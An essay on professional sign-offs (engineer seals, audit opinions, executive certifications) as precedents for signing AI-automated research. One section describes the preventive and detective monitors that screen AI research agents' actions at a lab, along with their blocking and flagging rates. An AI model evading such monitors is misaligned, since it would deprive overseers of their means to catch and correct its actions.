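# Signing for work done by others: engineers' seals, audit opinions and executive certifications as precedents for automated research

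## What a professional sign-off is, and where automated research stands

A professional sign-off is a formal statement by a named person or firm that a piece of work meets a standard, and the signer can be penalized if it does not. Often the signer did little or none of the work. Licensed engineers seal drawings produced by junior staff, audit firms give opinions on accounts kept by a company's own bookkeepers, and chief executives certify reports written by whole departments. AI laboratories now face a similar problem with automated research, in which AI systems do most of the experiments, code, analysis or writing while people direct or review. Whoever signs for the result is in the same position as the engineer or executive, except that software did much of the work that staff would have done.

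On 2 November 2023 Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, signed a certificate that went out with the company's annual report. It stated that he had reviewed the report and that, so far as he knew, it contained no untrue statement of a material fact. The report covered about $383 billion of sales by a company with some 161,000 employees. Cook, who trained as an industrial engineer, had not kept the books himself; Apple's finance staff compiled the figures. Luca Maestri, the chief financial officer, signed a matching certificate, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young signed an opinion that the accounts presented Apple's finances fairly.

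Cook's certificate has five parts, as does any other sign-off. The first is the statement itself, here that the report contains no material untruth to the signer's knowledge. The second is who may make it. Congress gave this duty to the holders of two offices and did not require any qualification in accounting. The third is what the signer must do first, which for Cook meant reading the report and seeing to the procedures that bring bad news to him. The fourth is the consequence of a false statement, which at worst is prison. The fifth is what cannot go ahead without the sign-off, in this case the filing of a complete annual report by Apple.

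It is useful to consider the five separately because a sign-off can be strong on one and weak on another. A severe penalty does little if the signer doesn't have to do anything before signing and can later credibly claim ignorance. Careful preparation by the signer also makes little difference if the work can go ahead unsigned.

### Three duties side by side

A licensed engineer's seal is the stamp and signature on final drawings and other engineering documents. Most US states let engineers seal only work over which they had responsible charge, which the profession's model law defines as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body, interprets this strictly and holds that an engineer who reviews drawings after others have prepared them, and had no part in the design, does not meet the definition. Its position does not bind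 state boards, but it describes the core of the duty well.

An audit opinion is an independent auditor's signed statement on whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly in all material respects. Something is material if it is large or important enough to matter to a reasonable investor. A team tests samples of the company's records under an engagement partner, who is responsible for the audit. The team must reach reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence. In the United States the firm signs in its own name, while in Britain and the European Union the engagement partner also signs personally.

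Cook and Maestri were performing a duty called officer certification. Congress gave it its present form in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a US public company must each sign a certification with every quarterly and annual report. Many of these officers first collect sub-certifications, which are statements signed by the lower-level managers they rely on.

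| | Engineer's seal | Audit opinion | Officer certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement made | The documents meet professional standards, and the engineer had responsible charge of them | The accounts present the company's finances fairly in all material respects | The report contains no material untruth, to the officer's knowledge, and presents the finances fairly |
| Who may make it | An engineer whom the state has licensed | An independent audit firm registered with the US audit regulator | The chief executive and the chief financial officer, each personally |
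| What the signer must do first | Control and supervise the work as it proceeds | Gather enough evidence for reasonable assurance | Review the report; maintain and evaluate the controls behind it |
| What follows if it is false | Loss of licence, fines, negligence suits | Fines, bars from practice, investor suits; prosecution for deliberate deceit | Civil penalties; up to 20 years in prison for a wilful false certificate |
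| What cannot go ahead without it | A building permit for most large structures | A compliant annual report | A complete quarterly or annual report |

The three professions differ most in what the signer must do before signing. An engineer may not seal drawings without having taken part in preparing them, but an auditor who helped prepare the accounts is no longer independent and may not give an opinion on them. The officer who certifies a report heads the organisation that produced it. "Human supervision" can therefore mean taking part in the work, inspecting it from outside or running the organisation that does it, and the signer's obligations are quite different in each case.

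### Grades of fault

How severely the law treats a signer depends on the signer's degree of blame. Suppose an engineer seals a calculation for a beam that turns out to be too weak. If a competent colleague would have caught the error, she was negligent, even if her mistake was honest. If she never opened the calculation, a licensing board could well find gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary care. Recklessness is the next grade up, and means that she saw an obvious risk and went ahead anyway. If she knew the beam was undersized and still sealed the drawing, she acted with knowledge, which is more serious again. In criminal law, wilfulness usually also requires that she knew she was breaking the law. In civil cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, it can mean only that she intended the act.

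The grade of fault can decide a case by itself. Lester Nay, president of a small Chicago brokerage, spent years persuading customers to put money into escrow accounts that did not exist. He hid the scheme partly by forbidding anyone else to open his mail. Ernst & Ernst, a forerunner of the firm that audits Apple, had audited the brokerage for two decades. When the fraud came out in 1968, the customers sued the auditors, arguing that a careful audit would have uncovered the mail rule and, through it, the fraud. They alleged negligence, not intent to deceive. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that negligence was not enough, because a private suit under the main anti-fraud rule of US securities law requires intent to deceive. Federal appeals courts have since accepted recklessness as well, but not negligence.

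The level of fault that triggers a penalty differs across the three duties. It is low for engineers but varies by state. California's statute lists negligence among the grounds for discipline, while the Texas statute lists gross negligence. The audit regulator can punish a single negligent breach but reserves its heaviest sanctions for reckless or intentional conduct and for repeated negligence. Officers face criminal penalties if they certify a report knowing that it falls short. The maximum is 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if the false certification is wilful. Under civil law, the SEC can also make both officers repay bonuses, even if they were not at fault, when misconduct by others forces the company to correct its accounts.

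A rule that punishes signers only for what they know gives them a reason not to find out. Congress addressed this in Sarbanes-Oxley by requiring officers to certify, in addition to the report, that they have designed procedures to bring material information to their attention and have evaluated whether those procedures work. An officer who set things up to avoid learning such information has therefore signed a false statement about the procedures.

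### Internal controls

Those procedures are internal controls, which an organisation uses to prevent or catch errors and fraud in its own records. Accountants distinguish preventive controls, which stop a bad entry before it happens, from detective controls, which find it afterwards. Having one employee approve payments and another record them is preventive, because neither can easily steal alone. A monthly comparison of the ledger with the bank's statement is detective. Nay's mail rule left a gap in the controls, because a clerk opening the post would have seen letters from customers about accounts that appeared nowhere in the books.

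The same case shows a limit of controls. Nay ran the firm, and a boss can override most of the procedures he imposes. Two employees can also defeat the separation of their jobs by colluding. For this reason, management and auditors say that controls give reasonable assurance, not certainty.

US public companies have had to maintain internal accounting controls since 1977. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, management must also assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the auditor gives a separate opinion on them. These controls make the officer's signature possible. Cook could not check Apple's transactions, but he could assess whether the system that recorded them was sound. Such controls help an engineer less, because responsible charge concerns her own involvement in the work, which a good checking system in her office does not replace.

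### How much research AI systems now do

Signing for AI-made research was a mostly hypothetical question until September 2026, when two laboratories published figures that make it a practical one.

In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the humans' total working time. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices.

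The 3.1 figure counts hours of running time, and an agent may spend an hour on something that a person would do in ten minutes, or on something that fails. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the number measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also cautions that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that an AI classifier judged success. High-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

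Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, had described a similar division of labour within the company. It reported that Anthropic's Claude models could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but lagged well behind them in choosing goals.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The estimate uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as the AI performing large portions of a task under close human direction, and AL4, the "leads" level, as the AI completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or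 above in August, and none was at AL5. The AL4 share had been under 1% in February.

To estimate that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, staff drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude grader assigned the automation level. Claude therefore helped to measure its own contribution, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports. The 26% is best read as an informed estimate by an interested party. The direction of change is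 more believable than the exact level, provided that Anthropic graded both months in the same way.

The step from AL3 to AL4 also matters for signatures, because it removes close direction. An engineer who gave a junior a one-paragraph brief and looked at the drawings only when they came back would have a weak claim to responsible charge under NSPE's reading of the term. AL4 does assume a supervising human, but it doesn't specify how closely that person supervises.

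Anthropic also described what an accountant would recognise as a system of controls. According to Mint, in August about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An online monitor, a preventive control, screened every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second monitor, a detective control, reviewed the agents' activity afterwards. It flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, reached a human. The blocking rate alone cannot show whether the first monitor is good, since a low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot.

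### Newer evidence, from November 2026

Outside evidence followed within two months. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It measured speed, whereas Anthropic's index measures shares of work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the fullest press account of the numbers, METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but called that share very uncertain. Anthropic staff told METR's researchers that the work still advanced mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous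 contributions.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed a majority of the evidence that its researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have given other developers a roadmap. Investors never see an auditor's working papers either, but a regulator can inspect those papers and punish the audit firm over them, whereas METR has no such regulator.

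Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI assistance doubles the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing to state that it had determined the threshold met. It based this determination on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though this assessment was uncertain.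 The two statements are compatible because one concerns the company's trajectory and the other a single model.

The chief executive, the chief financial officer and a majority of the directors must sign a company's registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Once the statement takes effect, investors can sue them over a material untruth in it. Their main defence is that they made a reasonable investigation and believed what they signed, so in practice they are liable for negligence.

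## The engineer's seal: what responsible charge requires

Responsible charge depends on what an engineer did while the work was under way, so she usually can't rely on investigating it afterwards, as a company director can before signing a prospectus that other people have drafted. State boards, courts and professional bodies disagree about how much she must have done and whether a careful check at the end can make up for her earlier absence.

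The standard definition of responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision comes from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the licensing boards of the US states and territories. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023) is a template for legislators and has legal force only where a state adopts it, sometimes with changes. The Maryland Code's *Business Occupations and Professions § 14-101*, for example, adds that the engineering must require "initiative, professional skill, and independent judgment". The NCEES definition looks stable, since none of the 13 motions from the model-law committee in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) would change it.

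Delegation is a normal part of the arrangement. Under the model law, an engineer's employees and subordinates need no licence of their own, provided that they leave final designs and decisions to her and that she has responsible charge of their work and verifies it. The short definition doesn't settle how close her supervision must be, so a companion text, NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022), sets four conditions, all of which she must meet and document:

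1. The client brought the request directly to her or to her firm.
2. She supervised the preparation of the documents and had input into them before they were complete.
3. She reviewed the final documents.
4. She had the authority to make any necessary changes to the final documents, and made them.

The first condition prevents a drafting service from selling a design and then finding an engineer to stamp it. The second excludes an engineer who only reviews the finished work, however carefully. The fourth addresses an engineer whose employer can ignore her objections. These conditions apply wherever the work is done. Alabama is stricter about location and requires a firm to have a resident licensed engineer exercising direct control and personal supervision at each office that offers engineering services, according to Alabama BELS's *The Standard* (2025), the newsletter of the state's licensing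 board.

NSPE interprets the model definition similarly, expecting the engineer in responsible charge to be active in the work "from conception to completion". She need not make every engineering decision herself, but anyone who makes one must be under her direction and authority. NSPE's rejection of after-the-fact review follows from this, since by then others have made the decisions without her.

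### What the states test

Under the California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge* section, number 404.1, an engineer who signs documents must be able to answer questions from other licensed engineers who are fully competent in the relevant field. The questions concern the engineering decisions made during her part in the project, and could cover the design criteria, the method of analysis, the choice of materials or the cost of alternatives. Her answers must be detailed enough to leave little doubt about her technical knowledge. She must show that she "made, or reviewed and approved" each decision and knew enough to do so, but she does not have to defend it as she would in court.

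That phrase gives the California engineer more room than NSPE would, because she can adopt a junior's decision if she understood it well enough to approve it. She must also be able to explain how much control she had and how she exercised it. Still, a board can test this years later by having a competent engineer question her.

North Carolina requires the signer to prove both knowledge of the work and control over it. *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, by the state board's lawyer, Wesley Tripp, explains the version of the rule that took effect on 1 May 2024. Previously an engineer could take responsible charge only of work by her own employees. The new rule also lets her take charge of a subcontractor's work, but it sets out her duties in more detail. She must have authority to change or reject the work, and must use it throughout the work's development. She must personally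 know the work's scope and limitations, be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, and accept full responsibility. She bears the burden of demonstrating all this, which includes keeping the calculations, drawings and other records. An engineer who supervised closely but kept no file could therefore lose a disciplinary case.

Tripp warned licensees that the change is not a relaxation and that they must still supervise the staff they hire. He also reprinted a ten-question test by Stacey Smith, a former board member, which he considers still relevant. Several of the questions are predictable, such as whether the engineer can require changes and whether she was involved from start to finish. Others concern whether she trained the people who did the work and whether she knows their methods and abilities. A signer who could answer every question about a drawing might still fail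 on those.

Oregon mostly tests the engineer's conduct. The *Responsible Charge* section of the Oregon Administrative Rules defines the term as supervision and control, as shown by "performing substantially" a list of acts. The engineer sets the method and the quality controls, communicates with clients, reviews designs and calculations, corrects errors and changes documents. A board can easily apply this list because letters, marked-up drawings and meeting notes are evidence of most of the items. But an engineer could perform the acts without understanding the design very well, and California's questioners would be more likely to discover that.

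### New York's written evaluation

New York lets engineers seal work that they neither prepared nor supervised. The rule published by the state education department (NYSED), which licenses engineers, makes it professional misconduct to seal documents that the engineer has neither produced nor thoroughly reviewed. An engineer who only reviewed the documents must write a thorough evaluation of the drawings, specifications and design calculations, with references to the applicable codes and standards. She must date, sign and seal the evaluation, state in it where the documents came from and whom the evaluation is for, and keep it for at least six years.

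NYSED's guideline *Professional Seals and Signatures* gives examples of when an engineer might appropriately seal documents prepared by someone else. They include house plans that a buyer has ordered by post from another state and a fast-food chain's standard restaurant design, which the engineer must adapt to the site. She can correct or add to the documents before sealing them. She may then be responsible for everything in them "as though the licensee had personally prepared all documents", unless she has noted on them that she reviewed only particular aspects. The procedure does not legalise unlicensed practice. An engineer who learns that an unauthorised firm has provided engineering services to a New York client should report it to the department.

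The state does enforce the paperwork requirement. Thomas Reilly, an engineer, sealed another person's renovation plans for a building in Huntington, on Long Island. There were two sets of drawings, dated 20 April and 3 June 1991, but Reilly had written only one evaluation, dated 13 April, a week before the first set. It lacked his seal and did not clearly identify the client. Reilly argued that the plans were drawn only to get a permit refused, so that the owner could apply for a variance. The hearing panel rejected the argument, and the Board of Regents fined him $1,000 and put him on probation for a year, with an ethics course. An appeal court upheld the penalty in 1998 (*Reilly v. Board of Regents*, FindLaw). The court did not mention any defect in the drawings, and Reilly was penalised because he could not produce a proper record of having checked them.

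### *Bird v. Missouri Board*

Missouri's highest court went further than New York in one respect, since it accepted review of another professional's work without requiring a written evaluation. In that case, a builder called Landmark hired the architect Allen McInnis in April 2001 to design a warehouse and office in Independence. The city's planning commission rejected the first plans and asked for changes. McInnis made the changes, billed Landmark an extra $17,000, and refused to sign or seal the plans until Landmark paid. Landmark instead hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, to finish the job.

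Bird had never supervised McInnis and had no connection with him. Bird reviewed the plans, prepared structural calculations, worked out the storm-water runoff, revised the roof structure and moved a doorway, then sealed every page. McInnis complained to the state licensing board, told the city that he had not authorised Landmark or Bird to use his drawings, and reported the drawings to the police as stolen. Bird asked the city for permission to withdraw the plans.

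The board argued that Bird had broken Missouri's regulations, which prohibited an engineer from sealing documents unless he had prepared them himself or had others prepare them under his "immediate personal supervision". The regulations defined this supervision as supervising each step and contributing before completion. The board did not claim that the design was unsafe. The state's Administrative Hearing Commission agreed that Bird had broken the rules, and the board suspended his licence for three years, followed by a year's probation. A lower court put the suspension on hold while he appealed.

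In June 2008, the Supreme Court of Missouri judges who heard the appeal in *Bird v. Missouri Board of Architects* unanimously reversed the discipline. Their reasoning has three steps.

The court first considered the purpose of the licensing statute, which required an engineer to seal final documents prepared by him or under his immediate personal supervision, and made him personally responsible for whatever he sealed. The court concluded that the statute allocated responsibility but did not require everything under the seal to be the original work of the engineer or his staff, and that the board could not use its regulations to go beyond the statute.

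The court then gave "prepared" its ordinary meaning. An engineer can prepare documents for submission without having drafted them, just as engineers routinely reuse standard details from textbooks and old drawings. Bird had reviewed the plans thoroughly, and nothing in the record suggested that he had failed to check and recalculate McInnis's figures where appropriate, so the court concluded that he had prepared them.

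The remaining regulation did prohibit sealing unsupervised work, but the court held that it applied only to the work of unlicensed subordinates, such as draftsmen. Without a licensed engineer's supervision, no qualified person has ensured that their work meets professional standards. An architect has already shown the state that he is competent, so the public does not need another licensed professional to supervise him. Bird had no means of supervising McInnis anyway. Missouri licensees who work on the same documents can add disclaimers showing who is responsible for which parts. Bird added none, so he was responsible for the whole project, which he accepted.

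The ruling does not help an engineer who stamps a draftsman's unsupervised work, and software, which holds no licence, is closer to the draftsman than to McInnis. It also does not help an engineer who seals work without checking it. A Missouri court had held engineers liable to discipline after the Hyatt Regency hotel walkways collapsed in Kansas City in 1981, and the judges contrasted Bird with those engineers because they had failed to review drawings for which they were responsible. The commission had acknowledged that Bird's review was thorough, so the court did not have to decide how much checking is enough.

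The court's distinction between licensed and unlicensed designers is open to question. McInnis was licensed, but he had refused to seal the drawings, so he had not formally accepted responsibility for them. His licence was evidence of his general competence, not of the quality of this design. Bird's own checking was the public's main protection in this case, and it would have worked just as well if a capable but unlicensed designer had drawn the plans. The distinction makes more sense as a rule for boards, which can't judge the skill of every draftsman, than as an explanation of why Bird's building was safe.

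### Involvement throughout, or a thorough check at the end

Neither NSPE, in its position statement, nor the Missouri court gave evidence on which practice lets fewer bad designs through. They disagree on principle, and there are good arguments on both sides.

The main argument for involvement throughout the design is that finished drawings leave a lot out. They show the beam the designer chose, but not necessarily the soil report he misread or the safer layout he dropped because of its cost. An engineer who was present while these choices were open knows about them and could have changed them cheaply. By the time she sees a completed set, the contractor may be waiting and every correction will cost the client money, which puts pressure on her to approve. If a check at the end were always enough, unlicensed firms could also sell designs to the public and pay an engineer a small fee for the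 stamp. Boards would then have to judge the quality of each check afterward, which is harder than establishing whether the engineer took part in the design.

There are also reasons to let engineers seal work that began under someone else. Projects often outlast the people who started them, because engineers retire, die or, like McInnis, fall out with the client. If only the original supervisor could seal a design, a second engineer would have to start again, and the client would pay twice for no obvious gain in safety. A newcomer may also notice a mistake that the design team no longer sees, which is one reason to keep auditors out of the bookkeeping. Finally, supervision rules can protect professionals' fees. The Missouri judges quoted the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn, who warned in 1956 that licensing should not become "an economic weapon" for licensees. They observed that the complaint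 against Bird looked like part of a fee dispute, and that the purpose of regulation was to protect the public.

The two sides are closer in practice than these arguments suggest, because the stricter texts also let an engineer take over work late. Under NCEES's provision for a "successor licensee", an engineer can take over when the original one is unavailable, or adapt a standard design to a new site. She must redo all the professional services, including the calculations and the research into building codes, and develop a complete design file. She can reuse only non-professional work such as drafting, and she must prove that she has complied. Missouri adopted nearly identical wording in 2003, too late to apply to Bird. In California, a successor can also take charge if she accepts responsibility for the engineering decisions and could pass the questioning, but the original engineer remains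 responsible for his own work.

In practice, the standards differ on how much of the engineering a latecomer must redo. Under the model rules and Missouri's 2003 wording, she must redo all of it. In Bird's case, which fell under the older Missouri rules, the court accepted a thorough review with recalculation where appropriate. New York requires a written comparison of the design with the codes. None of these standards allows her to sign after only reading the drawings.

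Whether an engineer can replace supervision by redoing the work afterward depends on the information she receives. Given the loads, spans and steel grades of a warehouse roof, a competent engineer can recalculate the whole structure without ever meeting its designer. A thorough check is then a substitute for supervision, and may be better than distracted supervision. But if the design rests on unrecorded site observations, or on tests whose failed results were not kept, she lacks the data to recalculate it. Involvement during the work is then the only reliable way to know whether the design is sound, and the stricter rule requiring that involvement is better.

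### Several signers on one project

A large building needs structural, electrical and mechanical engineers, and no single person is competent in everything, so the model rules divide responsibility for the documents. Two or more engineers may seal the same set if a note under each seal states the subject that engineer is responsible for, and the engineer responsible for each sheet must seal it. Anyone who revises a sealed document must describe and date the revision, and must also seal the revision if she is not the original signer. One engineer may coordinate the whole project, provided that the engineer responsible for preparing each technical segment seals it.

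Divided work can fail where the parts meet, and a New York rule addresses this. A design team may delegate the design of a component through a contractor if the component is ancillary to the main parts of the project. Before the work starts, the team must give the engineer who will design the component all the parameters it must satisfy, in writing. That engineer must have a licence or other legal authority to do the design, and must sign and certify it. The team must then confirm in writing that the component meets the specification and can be integrated into the overall design. The second engineer is therefore responsible for the component, and the team for the specification and the fit. Similarly, under the California section, an engineer who modifies part of an existing project is in charge of that part and whatever the modification affects, but not the rest.

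Clients sometimes want a seal on something that no engineer can properly certify. After construction, owners often ask for "as-built" drawings showing what the contractor built, which the engineer may know only from other people's notes. NCEES's *Policy Manual* (2025) does not classify such drawings as engineering work and warns that sealing them may break state law. If an engineer has to seal them anyway, it recommends a caveat that lists the sources and states that the engineer believes the drawing is correct but cannot guarantee its accuracy. The seal then certifies much less than usual, and anyone who misses the caveat could easily be misled.

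### Work inside companies

These requirements apply only where the law requires a licence, which it does not for much of American industry. Many states have an industrial exemption, under which a company's employees can do engineering on its own products without a licensed engineer in responsible charge, so the engineers who design a car's brakes may never need a seal. California exempts manufacturers, mining companies, utilities, research and development companies and other industrial corporations, but not for civil engineering. Texas exempts the research, development and design of products that a business manufactures, including software and semiconductor devices.

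Supporters of the exemption can argue that a manufacturer already has reasons to get designs right. It pays for recalls and lawsuits, and for some products, such as aircraft, a federal agency must approve the design. Members of the public who hire an engineer have less protection and find it hard to judge the work, so licensing helps them more. Opponents can reply that a defective product can injure far more people than a defective garage, and that a lawsuit comes only after the injury.

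The NCEES model law has no industrial exemption, so legislatures that keep one depart from it. Its exemptions clause covers other recognised professions, temporary licences for engineers from other states, and subordinates working under a licensee, but not in-house work. Its definition of engineering practice expressly includes the design of products, machines, processes and systems that could affect public health and safety. NCEES's *Approved Model Law Revisions* (2023) moved a separate clause on engineered products and systems into that definition.

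An exempt company can still appoint an unlicensed chief engineer to sign every design, but his signature is an internal approval and he has no licence to lose. Under the model rules, a licensed engineer must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority if someone overrules her professional judgment in a way that endangers the public. An unlicensed engineer in the same position can raise the matter with his manager, but the licensing rules do not require him to go further.

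## The auditor's opinion: supervision, evidence and the firm's signature

A US manufacturer that has sold shares to the public needs an outside auditor for its annual accounts, even if it doesn't need a licensed engineer for its products. Unlike an engineer, the auditor must not help prepare the accounts and must base her opinion on evidence her team gathers. Audit rules are therefore mostly about how much evidence is enough and who has to look at it.

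In the United States those rules come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that Congress established in 2002 and that the SEC oversees. An invented company helps show how they fit together. It makes garden tools and is listed on a stock exchange. In the year under audit it had sales of $600 million and a pre-tax profit of $40 million, and at year-end its customers owed it $60 million.

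### What the opinion claims

The PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the standard on auditors' general responsibilities, requires the audit team to obtain reasonable assurance that the toolmaker's accounts are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. The firm's opinion covers the accounts as a whole, and management remains responsible for them.

The opinion does not mean that every figure is right or that nobody at the company stole anything, and it gives no view on whether the shares are worth their price. The auditor has to add a paragraph if she has substantial doubt that the company can stay in business, but a company may still fail when the opinion has no such paragraph.

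The PCAOB explains reasonable assurance in terms of audit risk, not as a percentage. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated accounts. The team has to reduce that risk to an appropriately low level by gathering evidence.

A firm may give an unqualified, or clean, opinion only if its team has performed the audit to the PCAOB's standards and has enough evidence to conclude that the accounts are fair. A firm that signs without doing the work therefore breaks the rules even if the accounts turn out to be correct. The New York engineer Thomas Reilly was in a similar position when he sealed plans without a proper evaluation.

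If the team cannot get enough evidence, the firm must decline to give an opinion or resign. If the accounts are materially wrong, it must give a qualified or adverse opinion and explain why. The SEC generally does not accept annual accounts with either, so a company that learns one is coming will usually correct the figures first. Auditors exercise much of their influence in private discussions before the report is issued, and someone who reads a clean report can't tell how much the auditor made the company change.

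### Independence and who pays

Before accepting the toolmaker as a client, the audit firm must establish that it is independent in fact and in appearance. It is not independent if it cannot exercise objective and impartial judgment, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that it cannot.

More detailed rules address particular threats to independence. Nobody on the audit team may own shares in the toolmaker. The firm may not keep the toolmaker's books, design its financial systems or run its internal audit. Congress put these limits on services into Sarbanes-Oxley after Arthur Andersen had earned more from other services to Enron than from auditing it. The lead partner must step down after five years and wait another five before returning. US rules let the firm itself stay indefinitely, whereas EU law generally requires a listed company to change firms after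 ten years, with extensions in some cases.

The toolmaker pays for its own audit. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1301*, the auditor agrees on the terms of the work with the audit committee, a group of directors who are not part of management. Sarbanes-Oxley makes the committee responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor, so the chief financial officer, whose figures are being audited, does not make those decisions. But a partner who loses a large client still loses income and standing in her firm.

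Critics have proposed that a regulator or an insurer should choose the auditor and collect the fee. The case for the present arrangement is that shareholders, for whom the audit exists, are too scattered to hire anyone themselves, and their directors know the business better than an official would. The rules forbid a fee that depends on the result of the audit, and they require the company to publish what it pays the firm for auditing and for other services. The partner still has an interest in keeping the client, so the later checks on her judgment matter.

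### How large an error matters

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2101*, the engagement partner is responsible for planning the audit, although others may help her. An early decision is how large an error would be material. The definition of materiality comes from securities law, where the Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information.

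The court's definition contains no number, but a team planning its tests needs one. A common convention is 5% of pre-tax profit, which gives $2 million for the toolmaker. The team then sets a lower figure for individual accounts, known as tolerable misstatement, because several smaller errors could together exceed $2 million. This figure is often 75% of the overall threshold, or $1.5 million here. The team may also treat errors below, say, $100,000 as clearly trivial and leave them off the list of errors it adds up at the end.

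Smaller errors can still be material. In 1999 the SEC's staff warned companies and auditors not to rely on a percentage alone. Suppose the toolmaker's bank can call in its loan if annual profit falls below $39.8 million. An error of $400,000 that raised reported profit from $39.6 million to $40 million would be only 1% of profit, but investors would want to know about it.

The toolmaker's investors will probably never learn what threshold the team used, because US auditors do not have to disclose it in their reports. In Britain, the auditor of a listed company must state the threshold in her report and explain how she chose it.

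### Choosing what to examine

The toolmaker issues thousands of invoices a year, and the team will look at a small fraction, so it first assesses where a material misstatement is most likely. Cash in the bank is fairly easy to check. Sales in the last week of December are riskier, because managers who are short of their target could ship goods early or invent orders. The PCAOB tells auditors to presume that revenue carries a risk of fraud. Where the risk is higher, the team needs more persuasive evidence and closer supervision.

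Auditing textbooks express the trade-off as a formula:

audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

Detection risk is the chance that the team's own tests miss a material misstatement. Suppose the firm wants an audit risk of 5% for the money customers owe the toolmaker. If it assumes the recorded amount is certain to be wrong, its tests can have at most a 5% chance of missing the error. If it has tested the invoicing controls and found them sound, it might put the risk of misstatement at 25%. Its tests can then have up to a 20% chance of missing an error, since 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. Few auditors could justify such exact percentages, and many use grades such as high and low instead, but the reasoning is the same.

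Detection risk determines the size of the sample. The toolmaker's customers owe $60 million, and the tolerable misstatement is $1.5 million, or one dollar in every 40. Suppose the team picks recorded dollars at random and checks the whole invoice each one belongs to. If one dollar in 40 is false, a single pick has a 97.5% chance of missing the problem. The chance that 120 picks all miss it is 0.975 to the power of 120, or slightly under 5%. With 65 picks, the chance is about 19%. Good controls would therefore save the team nearly half of this work, if they are as good as the team believes.

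The number of invoices does not affect this calculation. If the total owed and the tolerable misstatement stay the same, 120 picks are enough for 9,000 invoices or for 900,000. An auditor can therefore give an opinion on a very large company without seeing most of its transactions.

The team also uses the sample to estimate errors in the rest. With 120 picks, each stands for $500,000 of the total. If one pick lands on an invoice that the toolmaker recorded at $10,000 instead of $8,000, the team applies the 20% overstatement to the $500,000 and estimates an error of $100,000, 50 times the $2,000 it found.

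Auditors also select items in other ways. *AS 1215*, the PCAOB's standard on audit documentation, includes the examples of taking every check over $10,000 from October's payments and taking every 40th sales invoice starting at number 452. Examining all the large checks may cover most of the money, but it gives no basis for estimating errors among the small ones.

Sampling works only if the team recognises a false invoice when it sees one. A forged invoice with a forged delivery note might pass, which is one reason auditors write to customers directly. The error must also be in the list the team samples from. No sample of the toolmaker's recorded debts would reveal a supplier's bill that the toolmaker left out of its books. To find that bill, the team has to start from other records, for example by taking payments made in January and checking whether the December accounts included the debts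 they settled.

### What the partner must do herself

Staff do most of the work in an audit. The PCAOB's supervision standard, *AS 1201*, lets the engagement partner delegate the tests and much of the supervision, but this does not reduce her own responsibility. She and her senior staff must tell team members what each procedure is for and what could affect its results, direct them to raise significant problems, and review the finished work to see whether it supports the conclusions.

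The partner must do part of the review personally. Before the firm releases its report, she has to read enough of the documentation to determine that:

- the team performed the audit as planned;
- its significant judgments were appropriate and it dealt properly with significant findings;
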